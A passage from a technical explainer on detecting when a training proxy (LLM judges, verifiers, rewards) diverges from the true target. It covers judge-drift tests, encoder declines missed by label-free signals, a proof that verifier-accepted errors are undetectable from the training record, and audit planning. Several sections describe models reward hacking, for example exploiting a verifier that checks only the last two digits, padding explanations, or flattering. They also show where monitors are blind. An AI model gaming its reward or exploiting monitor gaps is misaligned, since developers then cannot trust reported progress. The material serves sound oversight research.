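Li tested the monitor on ratings of assistant responses (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. One real change replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter grading prompt. The table shows results with 200 anchors, where the judge rescored one anchor after every five items. The stricter-prompt results use a guard window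 of 300 items, and half of those runs also included a real decline in the product.

| What changed | Verdict | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge version | judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Product only | none | 17 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Nothing | judge | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

(The abstract gives the perfect TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the table of results lists 120 runs.)

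The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution. The main test looks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have caused a "system" verdict even without anchors. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs when the guard window was 50 items, and in 10 when it was 300.

These results also depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the monitor detected the new judge version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li simulated a much harsher judge with this smaller budget, the main test usually raised an alarm first. On HelpSteer2, the monitor gave the verdict "system" in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. Even with 200 anchors, the median delay in detecting the new version on HelpSteer2 was 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings.

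A calibrated Page–Hinkley detector did much worse than the betting test on the same re-scored anchors. Li set its threshold on 60 separate streams without changes, to give a false-alarm rate of about 10%. It caught the new judge version in 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test. The 97% here is 58 of 60 runs, perhaps because this count excludes alarms raised before the change. With the stricter prompt on TL;DR, both methods caught the change every time.

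The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that replays stored scores from one family of judges, with one stream length and one change point. Ville's inequality doesn't depend on these choices, but the detection rates do.

The anchor test also tracks only the average gap, and a new judge can differ in other ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, on both the anchors and a larger pool. The new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, where the interval included zero. That small average hid a reordering, in which the new version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, though it wrote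 a different justification for each proposal.

Adding a constant to every score could correct most of Qwen's average shift, but it can't restore Gemma's old ranking or recover distinctions that Mistral no longer makes. Zhang and Yang therefore propose scoring about 200 anchors before adopting a new judge, to check whether it still separates good answers from bad and ranks them as before. They set the thresholds for these checks after seeing part of their data, and have since tested them on only two more pairs of judges. A developer who can run the judge locally can avoid the problem by keeping the same version throughout the run.

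### Declines that disappear in the average

A decline limited to one topic may hardly affect the overall average. If one of six equally common topics drops by 24 points, the average drops by 4. Li's main test tolerates drops of up to 5 points, to allow for errors in the baseline. A pooled test with that tolerance would accept this decline no matter how much data it used.

Li compared pooled tests with separate tests for each topic, using a mild decline in the helpfulness of creative-writing responses. The pooled version missed the decline in every run:

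| Share of items scored by the strong judge | Missed by pooled tests | Missed by separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 28% |

With a more severe decline and a 20% share, the pooled tests missed 68% of the runs and the separate tests 12%.

Separate tests also have drawbacks. Each uses only its own topic's data, and the developer has to divide the false-alarm limit among them. HelpSteer2 has 30 combinations of topic and quality, so with a 10% limit each test needs a wealth of 300 to raise an alarm, instead of 10 for a single test. The wait depends on the logarithm of the wealth, so each test needs about 2.5 times as much evidence. To save anchors, Li doesn't divide the anchor test by topic, so it might miss a change that affects only how the judge grades code, for example.

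### Showing that nothing important changed

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes, so even a monitor that never bets would satisfy it. In 17 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the product declined, the verdict was "none". When Li repeated the test for other topics and qualities, the monitor missed every decline in math, so the lack of an alarm doesn't prove stability.

Zhou and colleagues test whether a model has stayed stable by having people label answers from its old and new versions, one prompt at a time. Each prompt scores +1, −1 or 0, as in the paired comparison of checkpoints. Four betting tests compare the average score with a tolerance on either side of zero. The developer can declare the change negligible only after rejecting both a gain and a loss larger than the tolerance, as in an equivalence test. The other possible decisions are "improved" and "worsened",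 and labeling may also stop with no decision.

This takes a lot of labels. Suppose the true change is zero, the tolerance is 3 points, and one version is right and the other wrong on 15% of prompts. Without help from a judge, the growth rate of each test is roughly

0.03² / (2 × 0.15) = 0.003 per label

To keep the chance of a wrong decision below 5%, each test needs a wealth of 40, which takes about log(40)/0.003, or 1,230 labels. The real number would be somewhat higher, because the monitor has to estimate how much to bet and both tests have to succeed. Prompts on which the two versions give the same final answer need no label, which reduces the labeling for short answers but not for essays.

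A judge can reduce the number of labels by predicting each outcome. For each randomly chosen prompt that a person labels, the estimate is

average predicted change + (human outcome − predicted outcome) / r

where r is how often the developer samples that prompt, relative to uniform sampling. The second term corrects the judge's errors on average, even if the judge is biased. Zhou and colleagues cite a result that this kind of correction saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

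### When training fools an unchanged judge

In a training run, the model may learn to write answers that the judge overrates, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. Re-grading the anchors can't detect this, because they are old answers and the judge still grades them as before. The main test can't detect it either, because the scores are rising, so the verdict would be "none". In the science experiment on rubric-based training described earlier, the proxy judge stayed the same, so re-scoring old answers would have shown nothing unusual.

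Fresh human labels on current outputs fill this gap. If the judge disagrees with people about the old anchors more than it did at the start, the judge has changed. If the disagreement has grown only on current outputs, the model is producing answers that the judge grades inaccurately, either because they exploit a weakness in the judge or because they cover subjects unfamiliar to it.

Suppose the judge's scores imply a gain of 8 points since the baseline. People label 200 randomly chosen prompts, a number fixed in advance, and the outcomes average 10 points below the judge's predictions. If these differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 2.8 points. The corrected estimate is a loss of 2 points, with a 95% interval from −7.5 to +3.5. The developer knows that the judge overstates the gain, because 10 points is about 3.5 standard errors. But with a harm margin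 of 3 points, the verdict on the target is still "inconclusive".

The choice of prompts to label also matters, because a judge that the model has learned to fool may be confident and wrong. The common practice of saving labels by concentrating on answers where the judge is unsure can miss such errors. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two prompts. On the first, the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right, and on the second it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one right. The usual method labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. Their method sets a minimum labeling rate for each prompt, in proportion to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and this minimum is about twice as high for the first prompt. They designed the rule to reach decisions with fewer labels, but it also directs human attention to the confident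 judgments that an exploit would produce.

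## Monitoring without measuring the target

Held-out tests and human labels cost money at every checkpoint. Throughout training, the developer also has free access to other measurements, such as the loss, the reward, the distance from the starting model and statistics of the network's internal features. If some of these reliably changed when the proxy and target diverged, the developer could monitor them and measure the target only after seeing such a change.

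### Image encoders that lost what they had learned

Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from data without labels, already depends on signals that don't measure the target. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested such signals on synthetic images whose true content was known. A simulator generated each image from three numbers, two for the shape of a particle's energy deposit and one for the particle's energy. An encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, learned from pairs of images that had the same three numbers and differed only in random graininess.

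The training method was a reduced version of LeJEPA. One term in its loss is low when the network gives similar outputs for both images in a pair. A second term, SIGReg, pushes the outputs toward a normal distribution, so the network can't get a low loss by giving every image the same output.

The loss is the proxy, and the target is what Kakati calls readability. Kakati fitted a linear regression to predict the three numbers from the features of 4,000 images. Readability is the share of variance (R²) that the regression explains on another 2,000 images, averaged over the three numbers.

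In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly by 0.14 to 0.28 and never returned to its peak. Chance in the test images probably doesn't explain the falls, because scores for the two shape numbers changed by less than 0.02 when Kakati rescored a group of declining runs on new images. More flexible, nonlinear readouts also showed the fall, although the lost information may remain in a form that none of them could recover.

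Meanwhile, the loss kept falling, and most of the eleven label-free signals that Kakati followed kept improving. At every checkpoint after the decline began, eight of them were better in the declining runs than in runs without a decline. One of the eight was RankMe, which measures how evenly the features vary in different directions. Developers treat a drop in RankMe as a sign that the encoder is collapsing, but here it rose.

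RankMe can rise during a decline because it measures how evenly features vary across directions, regardless of what they represent. In nearly every decline, the encoder lost the same combination of the three numbers, while other combinations stayed readable. Features can vary in many directions without encoding that combination.

Choosing checkpoints by these signals also worked badly. In every declining run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the one with the highest RankMe both came at or after the start of the decline. The chosen checkpoint's readability was a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, which is no better than always choosing the last one.

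### How change-point detectors raise an alarm

A signal that keeps improving while the target declines might still improve at a different rate once the decline begins. Change-point detectors are designed to detect such shifts. Kakati tried three standard ones: CUSUM (cumulative sum), EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) and Page–Hinkley.

The betting tests used on judges need a known average for the case in which nothing has changed. A training signal has no such average, because it also drifts in healthy runs. Kakati therefore trained control runs, four for each of two network designs, on a different distribution of shapes that produced no declines. In one version of the procedure, each signal's change over the last ten epochs (training periods of 64,000 image pairs) became

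v = (change − median change in the control runs) / spread among the control runs

where the median comes from the same stage of training. A v of 2 means that the signal rose faster than usual for that stage by twice the typical spread.

CUSUM subtracts a slack of 0.5 from each v and adds up the results, but never lets the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + v − 0.5)

It keeps a matching total for unusually low values and reports the larger of the two. EWMA takes an average in which older values count for less and less, and reports its size without the sign:

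A = 0.2v + 0.8 × previous A

Page–Hinkley keeps a running total of v − 0.5, which can fall below zero. Its output is the total's rise from its lowest point or its fall from its highest, whichever is greater. Kakati fed it the accumulated sum of the v values so that it would respond to shifts in the signal's level as well as its pace. The table instead uses the same invented values for all three detectors to show how they differ.

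| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| EWMA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

None of these values is remarkable alone, but four high ones in a row raise the values of all three detectors. Page–Hinkley also moves at the first two checkpoints because the slack lowers its total even when nothing happens. With v at zero, the Page–Hinkley value would grow by 0.5 per checkpoint, so its threshold has to come from control runs of the same length.

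Each detector's threshold was 1.1 times its highest value in any control run. For example, if CUSUM peaked at 2.5 in the controls, its threshold would be 2.75 and the alarm in the table would come at checkpoint 5.

This rule gives no guaranteed false-alarm rate, as Kakati acknowledges. If a new healthy run behaves like the four controls, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run exceeds all the controls one time in five. The extra 10% margin lowers that chance by an unknown amount. Without that margin, getting the chance down to 5% would take 19 control runs. The monitored runs also used different shape distributions from the controls, so even the one-in-five figure might not apply.

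### A third of the declines at best

Kakati tested the detectors on 26 declining runs and 13 runs without a decline. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the decline began. Three signals did best, each with timely alarms in 9 of the 26 declining runs, while the loss gave at most 4. Of the three, SIGReg raised false alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, α-ReQ (which measures how quickly variation falls off from one feature direction to the next) in 5, and TwoNN (an estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy) in 6 or 7.

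Even 9 out of 26 is optimistic, because Kakati picked these pairings after seeing the results from about 160 combinations of signal, detector and threshold procedure. The winner's curse therefore applies to them as it does to checkpoints. SIGReg's result came from a version of the threshold procedure that compared each run with its own epochs 30 to 60, but 7 of the 26 declines began during those epochs. A developer who ran every combination at once would catch more declines but also get many more false alarms.

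The evidence comes from one image generator and small encoders, most of them with 0.7 million parameters. The decline also depended on the training setup. When Kakati raised the weight of SIGReg to its recommended value, three of ten runs declined instead of nine. None of the ten runs with a masked autoencoder declined. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Nobody yet knows how common such declines are with natural images and larger networks.

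The missed alarms also don't prove that the signals contained no information about the decline, because a mistaken version of LiDAR, one of the eleven signals, detected it well. LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images spread over the feature directions. Each group should contain images with the same three numbers, but in the first version of the study Kakati built groups that shared only the energy and varied in shape. With those groups, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and raised at most one false alarm in the 13 healthy runs.

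The mistaken groups differed mainly in energy, so LiDAR changed when energy became harder to read from the features. To build such groups, a developer has to know which properties of the images matter and be able to vary one while holding another fixed. In ordinary self-supervised training, the developer doesn't have that knowledge. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so a developer who used it as a quality score would have seen the decline as an improvement.

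### When the training record contains no evidence

A better detector could find the decline in the encoder runs, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe a case where no detector can. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. For example, a verifier that runs code against a set of tests accepts code that passes those tests but fails on other inputs. Training rewards these accepted errors as much as correct answers.

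They ask whether the existence of accepted errors can be detected from the training record. They define the record broadly to include every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

Take a coding run and two possibilities. In the sound case, every program that the tests accept is correct. In the flawed case, 30% of the accepted programs are wrong. The prompts, tests, starting model and training procedure are the same in both, and so are the random choices made along the way. The proof then has three steps:

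1. Both runs start from the same model, so their records agree at the start.
2. If the records agree up to some point, both runs draw the same next prompt and the model writes the same response. The tests give the same verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether the program is really correct. The model therefore receives the same update, and the records still agree. By induction, they agree throughout training.
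3. A monitor computes its answer from the record, so it gives the same answer in both cases. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the sound case. If it stays silent, it misses the errors in the flawed case.

Letting the random choices vary doesn't change the result, because the two cases match for every possible set of choices. The record therefore has the same probability distribution in both, and

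P(alarm in the flawed case) = P(alarm in the sound case)

The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that stops 5% of sound runs also stops 5% of flawed ones, so it does no better than stopping runs at random.

By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the record which ones, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" on all the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged.

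### Why more data does not help

An underpowered test is a different problem because more data can fix it. In the opening example, increasing the number of questions from 100 to 1,300 raised the power to detect a 3-point gain from 12% to 80%, because each question added a little evidence. An extra verdict from the verifier adds no evidence about accepted errors. The record is equally probable in the flawed case and the sound one, whether it covers ten responses or ten million, so a betting test could not use it to distinguish the two cases.

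More responses make the acceptance rate more precise, but the acceptance rate is only the proxy. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind can't determine it. Measuring an unidentifiable target requires a different kind of data, not just the larger sample that an underpowered test needs.

Moya and colleagues built a small task to show how far a proxy and its target can diverge in this way. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in its last two digits. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

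### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, and that the record contains no other evidence of correctness. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, even more possibilities fit the record, so the developer is no better off. The proof no longer holds if the record includes even a few human labels or a held-out test with known answers.

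The most important assumption concerns what the monitor knows about the task. Moya and colleagues rule out a guarantee that holds for every definition of correctness compatible with the verdicts, but they don't claim that every monitor fails on every task. The responses are part of the record, and someone who understands the task can learn a lot by reading them. If a program just returns the expected test outputs, a programmer can see that it's wrong without any label. Knowing what the program was supposed to do rules out the sound case, so the proof no longer applies.

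Training signals can therefore be useful when the developer has a good idea of what an exploit would look like. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey several signals of this kind:

- Evaluator stress tests alter the model's answers and check whether the reward responds more to formatting than to content.
- The Cluster Separation Index looks for answers that lie far from the usual ones in the reward model's internal representation.
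- Energy loss is a sharp fall in the size of the values in the model's last layer, which can mean that the model has begun to ignore the prompt.

Each of these relies on a guess about exploits. The energy-loss signal, for example, might miss an exploit that uses the details of the prompt.

KL distance is the most common signal and assumes the least, but Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose a model used to open 5% of its answers with flattery and now does so in 60%, and nothing else about its answers has changed. The KL distance is

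0.6 × log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.1

The KL distance would be the same if the model had learned to check its arithmetic instead of to flatter. It is also much smaller than the 5.9 nats that come from choosing the best of 1,000 answers, so a KL limit loose enough to allow useful training would also allow the flattery.

Outside knowledge can also come from a specification. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in a widely used library's version of GRPO. The bug replaced the separate ratio for each token with an average over the whole response. The loss fell as usual even though the gradients were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published description of the method.

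### What random audits add

In an audit, someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. A single confirmed error rules out the sound case. In the digit task, about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong, so auditing one at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

Rare errors take more audits to find. If a share p of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error share that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

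(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3, and it gives a limit of 6% after 50 clean audits and 1% after 300. The table shows the exact limits and the chance of finding at least one error when errors are present.

| Random audits | Upper limit on the error share if none finds an error | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong |
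|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | practically 100% | 95% |

If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, these limits also say something about the target, because

accuracy = acceptance rate × (1 − error share)

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 66% on a large number of responses, and 50 random audits at the later checkpoint find no errors. Accuracy was at most 60% at the earlier checkpoint and is at least 0.66 × 0.942, or about 62%, at the later one. The developer can conclude that accuracy rose, even without auditing the earlier checkpoint. If acceptance had risen only to 62%, the later accuracy would be at least 58.4%. That rules out a loss of more than 1.6 points, which is within the 3-point harm margin used earlier, but it doesn't establish a gain.

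A few hundred audits are enough because the verifier has already screened every answer, and the audits only have to put an upper limit on its error rate. This advantage disappears when mistakes are common. Even one error in 300 audits raises the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The limits hold only for answers chosen at random from those that the current model gives and the verifier accepts. If the developer audits only answers that look suspicious, a clean result gives no such limit on the rest. The auditor also has to recognize errors. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the earlier accuracy could have been above 60%, so the developer would also have to audit rejected answers. Further training can make a rare exploit common after a clean audit, so the developer has to spread the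 audits over the run.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. They use the audited errors to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors less likely. When they audit only a random share of answers, they give each audited error more weight to account for unchecked errors. They then remove any part of the change that would slow the growth of the acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate grows as before while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

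In the digit task, this correction raised accuracy on test prompts to 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer, and to 95.2% with audits of a random quarter. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every error the model might produce and the labels are always right. A quarter of all accepted answers is also far more than most developers could have people check. Once audits influence training, the model may learn to exploit the auditor's mistakes, so the developer needs separate audits to measure the target.

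### Random noise and a missing rule

A verifier's mistakes don't necessarily harm the model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several kinds of mistake on a task with an exact score. The task is to explain why an access policy allows or blocks an action, given ten features such as the tool and the user's role. For each decision, a program can list every minimal set of features that determines it. An explanation scores well if it cites the features that matter and leaves out the others.

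A model with 4 billion parameters was trained against weakened versions of this verifier, while the exact version scored every answer without affecting the training. The noisy versions had a fixed probability of misreading whether an answer cited each feature. Another version used an outdated policy with one rule missing. On one policy, removing the most influential rule changed the decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 possible situations. Two more versions did not penalize citing irrelevant features. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision (sufficiency), and the other checked only how many of the relevant features were cited (recall).

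The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two random seeds.

| Training verifier | Its own score late in training | True score on 96 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| 5% noise | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | 0.46 | 0.641 |
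| Sufficiency only | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 |

The missing rule did no measurable harm, since both runs finished within the range of the exact verifier's two runs. Noise of 15% or 30% did measurable harm, and those three runs ended well below the exact verifier's runs. They also ended below the starting score, although one of those drops is only 1.7 standard errors. Even 15% noise affects about 80% of explanations, because it applies separately to each of ten features.

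A systematic mistake is not always worse than a random one. The training method compares answers to the same question, so it depends mainly on how the verifier ranks them. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations with known true scores and counted how often it scored the worse one higher. The rate was 4% for both the missing influential rule and the 5% noise, and neither did much damage in training. The rate was 14% and 31% for the two heavier noise levels, and 21% for the sufficiency check.

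The damaging systematic mistakes rewarded something the model could easily do more of. Under the sufficiency check, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted this padding, so counting cited features worked as a warning without measuring the true score. The count would not have revealed the noisy verifiers, because citations stayed within the normal range in those runs.

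The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. In a second implementation, all ten runs with the sufficiency check scored below their controls, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The losses were between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs.

A developer can detect random noise in a verifier without knowing the right answers by having it score the same explanation twice. This doesn't reveal a missing rule, because the verifier makes the same mistake both times. In these experiments, the missing rule was harmless, but noise that repeated scoring could have detected did real damage.

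The verifiers' scores were no better at indicating harm. In the two runs with one rule missing, the verifier gave the model only 0.62 and 0.46 late in training, although the model's true scores had risen to 0.875 and 0.840. The sufficiency check gave almost perfect scores to models that had become worse. A developer who relied on the reported reward would have stopped the two runs that improved and continued the two that got worse.

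## A monitoring procedure that can answer "inconclusive"

No signal from inside training reliably replaces a measurement of the target. The developer therefore has to plan how often to measure it, how precisely, and what to do after each result. A workable plan has six steps, and the first four come before training starts:

1. Fix the baseline and the harm margin.
2. Decide how many tests to run, and set the confidence level to match.
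3. Calculate the smallest loss each test can detect. If it exceeds the margin, reserve more questions.
4. Write down what action follows each verdict. "Inconclusive" must not count as a pass.
5. At each checkpoint, report the verdict with its interval and the number of questions.
6. After an inconclusive verdict, collect the reserved evidence before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

### Planning an invented run

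Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about tax rules. The proxy is a reward model's score, converted into a probability that the answer is correct. The target is the share of answers to held-out questions that tax advisers mark correct. The original model scores 60%.

The developer sets the harm margin by comparing the cost of lost accuracy with the cost of a repair. The finished model will answer a million questions a month for three months, and correcting each wrong answer costs about $2, so losing one point of accuracy costs $60,000. Repairing the reward and repeating the run would cost $180,000. The developer would therefore act on a loss of 3 points or more.

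Deriving the margin from the test's sensitivity instead would be a mistake. A developer whose test can detect only 5-point losses could set the margin at 5 points and get more reassuring verdicts, but a 3-point loss would still cost $180,000. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the developer compared each checkpoint with the one before, five successive 2-point losses would each fall within the margin but add up to 10 points.

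A margin in points doesn't suit rare, severe failures. The developer of an agent that might delete a customer's data would instead set a maximum failure rate. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The developer plans to test five checkpoints on 1,000 questions each. If a checkpoint's result is inconclusive, they can add 3,000 reserved questions and test it once more, so there may be up to ten tests in total. Bonferroni's correction sets an error limit of 0.5% for each test, so every interval extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The chance that all ten intervals contain the true changes is then at least 95%, which limits false reassurance as well as false alarms.

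Chandrahas's library also includes Holm's method, a less strict correction that first ranks the p-values of all the comparisons. A developer who has to act at the first checkpoint can't use it because the later p-values don't exist yet. If the number of checkpoints isn't fixed in advance, anytime-valid tests are a better choice than either correction.

At the 0.5% level, the minimum detectable effect is 2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65 standard errors. If 15% of answers change between the baseline and a checkpoint, the minimum is 4.5 points with 1,000 questions and 2.2 points with 4,000. The smaller test would detect a 3-point loss only 36% of the time, versus 98% for the larger one. The smaller test is still useful for screening, because if accuracy has truly risen by 2 points, it rules out a harmful loss about 90% of the time.

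### Five checkpoints and three verdicts

The proxy rises throughout the run:

| Checkpoint | Proxy gain (points) | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Target change (points) | 99.5% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 70 | 40 | +3.0 | +0.1 to +5.9 | Harmful loss ruled out |
| 2 | 7 | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | +2.0 | −1.3 to +5.3 | Harmful loss ruled out |
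| 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 75 | 75 | 0.0 | −3.4 to +3.4 | Inconclusive |
| 3, extended | 9 | 4,000 | 310 | 290 | +0.5 | −1.2 to +2.2 | Harmful loss ruled out |
| 4 | 11 | 1,000 | 70 | 85 | −1.5 | −5.0 to +2.0 | Inconclusive |
| 4, extended | 11 | 4,000 | 280 | 336 | −1.4 | −3.1 to +0.3 | Inconclusive |
| 5 | 13 | 1,000 | 70 | 120 | −5.0 | −8.8 to −1.2 | Divergence shown |

At checkpoint 3, adding the reserved questions makes the result conclusive, and the run continues. The longer test also shows that the target has gained at most 2.2 points while the proxy has gained 9. That may be weak divergence, so the developer starts reading answers to find out what the reward model is rewarding.

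At checkpoint 4, the reserve isn't enough. The interval still includes both zero and a 3-point loss, so the developer holds back this checkpoint and continues training in a restricted setting, where the only risk is the cost of the computation.

The developer finds divergence at checkpoint 5 without using the reserve. The true loss could be as small as 1.2 points, so they know that the target fell but not that it fell by more than the margin. They stop the run and go back to checkpoint 3, the latest one where they had ruled out a harmful loss. Because test scores influenced that choice, they score checkpoint 3 again on fresh questions before release.

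A monitor that passed every checkpoint without a significant fall would have passed checkpoint 4 as well, and the developer might have released it.

### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose 5% of checkpoints have truly diverged, and the test raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The chance that an alarm is right is then

0.05 × power / (0.05 × power + 0.95 × 0.05)

The table applies this to 10,000 checkpoints, of which 500 have diverged.

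| Power | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Missed divergences | Chance of divergence after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 475 | 24% | 350 | 3.7% |
| 60% | 300 | 475 | 39% | 200 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 | 0.6% |

At 30% power, three alarms in four are false, and the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of divergence only from 5% to 3.7%. At 90% power, the absence of an alarm is strong evidence against divergence, but half the alarms are still false because healthy checkpoints are much more common than divergent ones. To make alarms more reliable than this, the false-alarm rate must be lower. In the tax example, an unchanged model sets off an alarm only 0.25% of the time (half of 0.5%, because only falls count), so an alarm from the 1,000-question test is right 88% of the time despite the test's 36% power.

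When the test raises no alarm, it has either ruled out a harmful loss or been inconclusive. The next table separates these two cases, assuming that diverged checkpoints have lost exactly 3 points and the rest haven't changed.

| Verdict with 1,000 questions | Probability if diverged | Probability if unchanged | Chance of divergence after this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence shown | 36% | 0.25% | 88% |
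| Inconclusive | 64% | 64% | 5% |
| Harmful loss ruled out | 0.25% | 36% | 0.04% |

The inconclusive verdict leaves the chance of divergence at 5%, the same as before the test. But if healthy checkpoints usually gain 2 points instead of staying the same, they get an inconclusive verdict only about 10% of the time, so that verdict raises the chance of divergence to 25%.

### Four ways to buy power

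The developer can test more questions, sample several answers to each question, compare both models on the same questions, or add cheap scores from a judge model. The table compares these options in the tax example, where n is 1,000. It counts only the advisers' grades of the new checkpoint's answers, because the developer can reuse the baseline's grades.

| Method | Formula for the standard error | Grades needed | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
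|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | √(2p(1 − p)/n) | 1,000 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Same questions (pairing) | √(Var(d)/n) | 1,000 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Pairing, four times the questions | √(Var(d)/(4n)) | 4,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Pairing, four answers per question | √((B + W/4)/n) | 4,000 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Pairing, plus judge scores on N = 20,000 other questions | √(Var(d) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))/n) | 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

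Pairing requires nothing extra if the developer has kept the baseline's answers. It helps less as the model moves away from the baseline, because the two models agree on fewer answers. In the invented run, the share of answers that changed rose from 11% at checkpoint 1 to 19% at checkpoint 5, which raised the standard error by about 30%.

Adding questions reduces chance error, but halving the detectable effect takes four times as many questions. The new questions also have to be like the old ones. If they are easier or all come from one topic, the larger test measures a different target.

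Sampling more answers to each question averages out W, the variance from randomness in the answers, but not B, the variance between questions. With the table's assumed values of 0.05 for B and 0.10 for W, even unlimited answers to the same 1,000 questions would leave a standard error of 0.7 points. For the same number of graded answers, new questions reduce the error more than repeated answers do. Because repeated answers to one question are not independent, Chandrahas's library calculates intervals by resampling whole questions.

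The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects many automatic scores with a few trusted labels, much as Zhou and colleagues do with their judge's predictions. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the problem using 100 human labels and 5,000 from an automatic rater. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±10 points with the human labels and ±1.4 with the automatic ones, but if the rater is biased, the narrower interval can be centered on the wrong value.

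Let d be the change on a question according to the advisers and f the change according to the judge. The advisers grade n randomly chosen questions, and the judge scores those and N others. The combined estimate is

average d on the n questions + λ × (average f on the N questions − average f on the n questions)

The term in brackets shows whether the n questions happened to be unusually favorable or unfavorable, as far as the judge can tell. Its average is zero even if the judge is biased. The best weight λ is

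Cov(d, f)/Var(f) × N/(N + n)

If N is very large, n trusted labels become worth n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between d and f. With 1,000 labels, a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about 1,330, 0.7 about 1,960, and 0.9 about 5,260. Judges can also be compared by how many labels they save, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) discusses this for automatic metrics in general.

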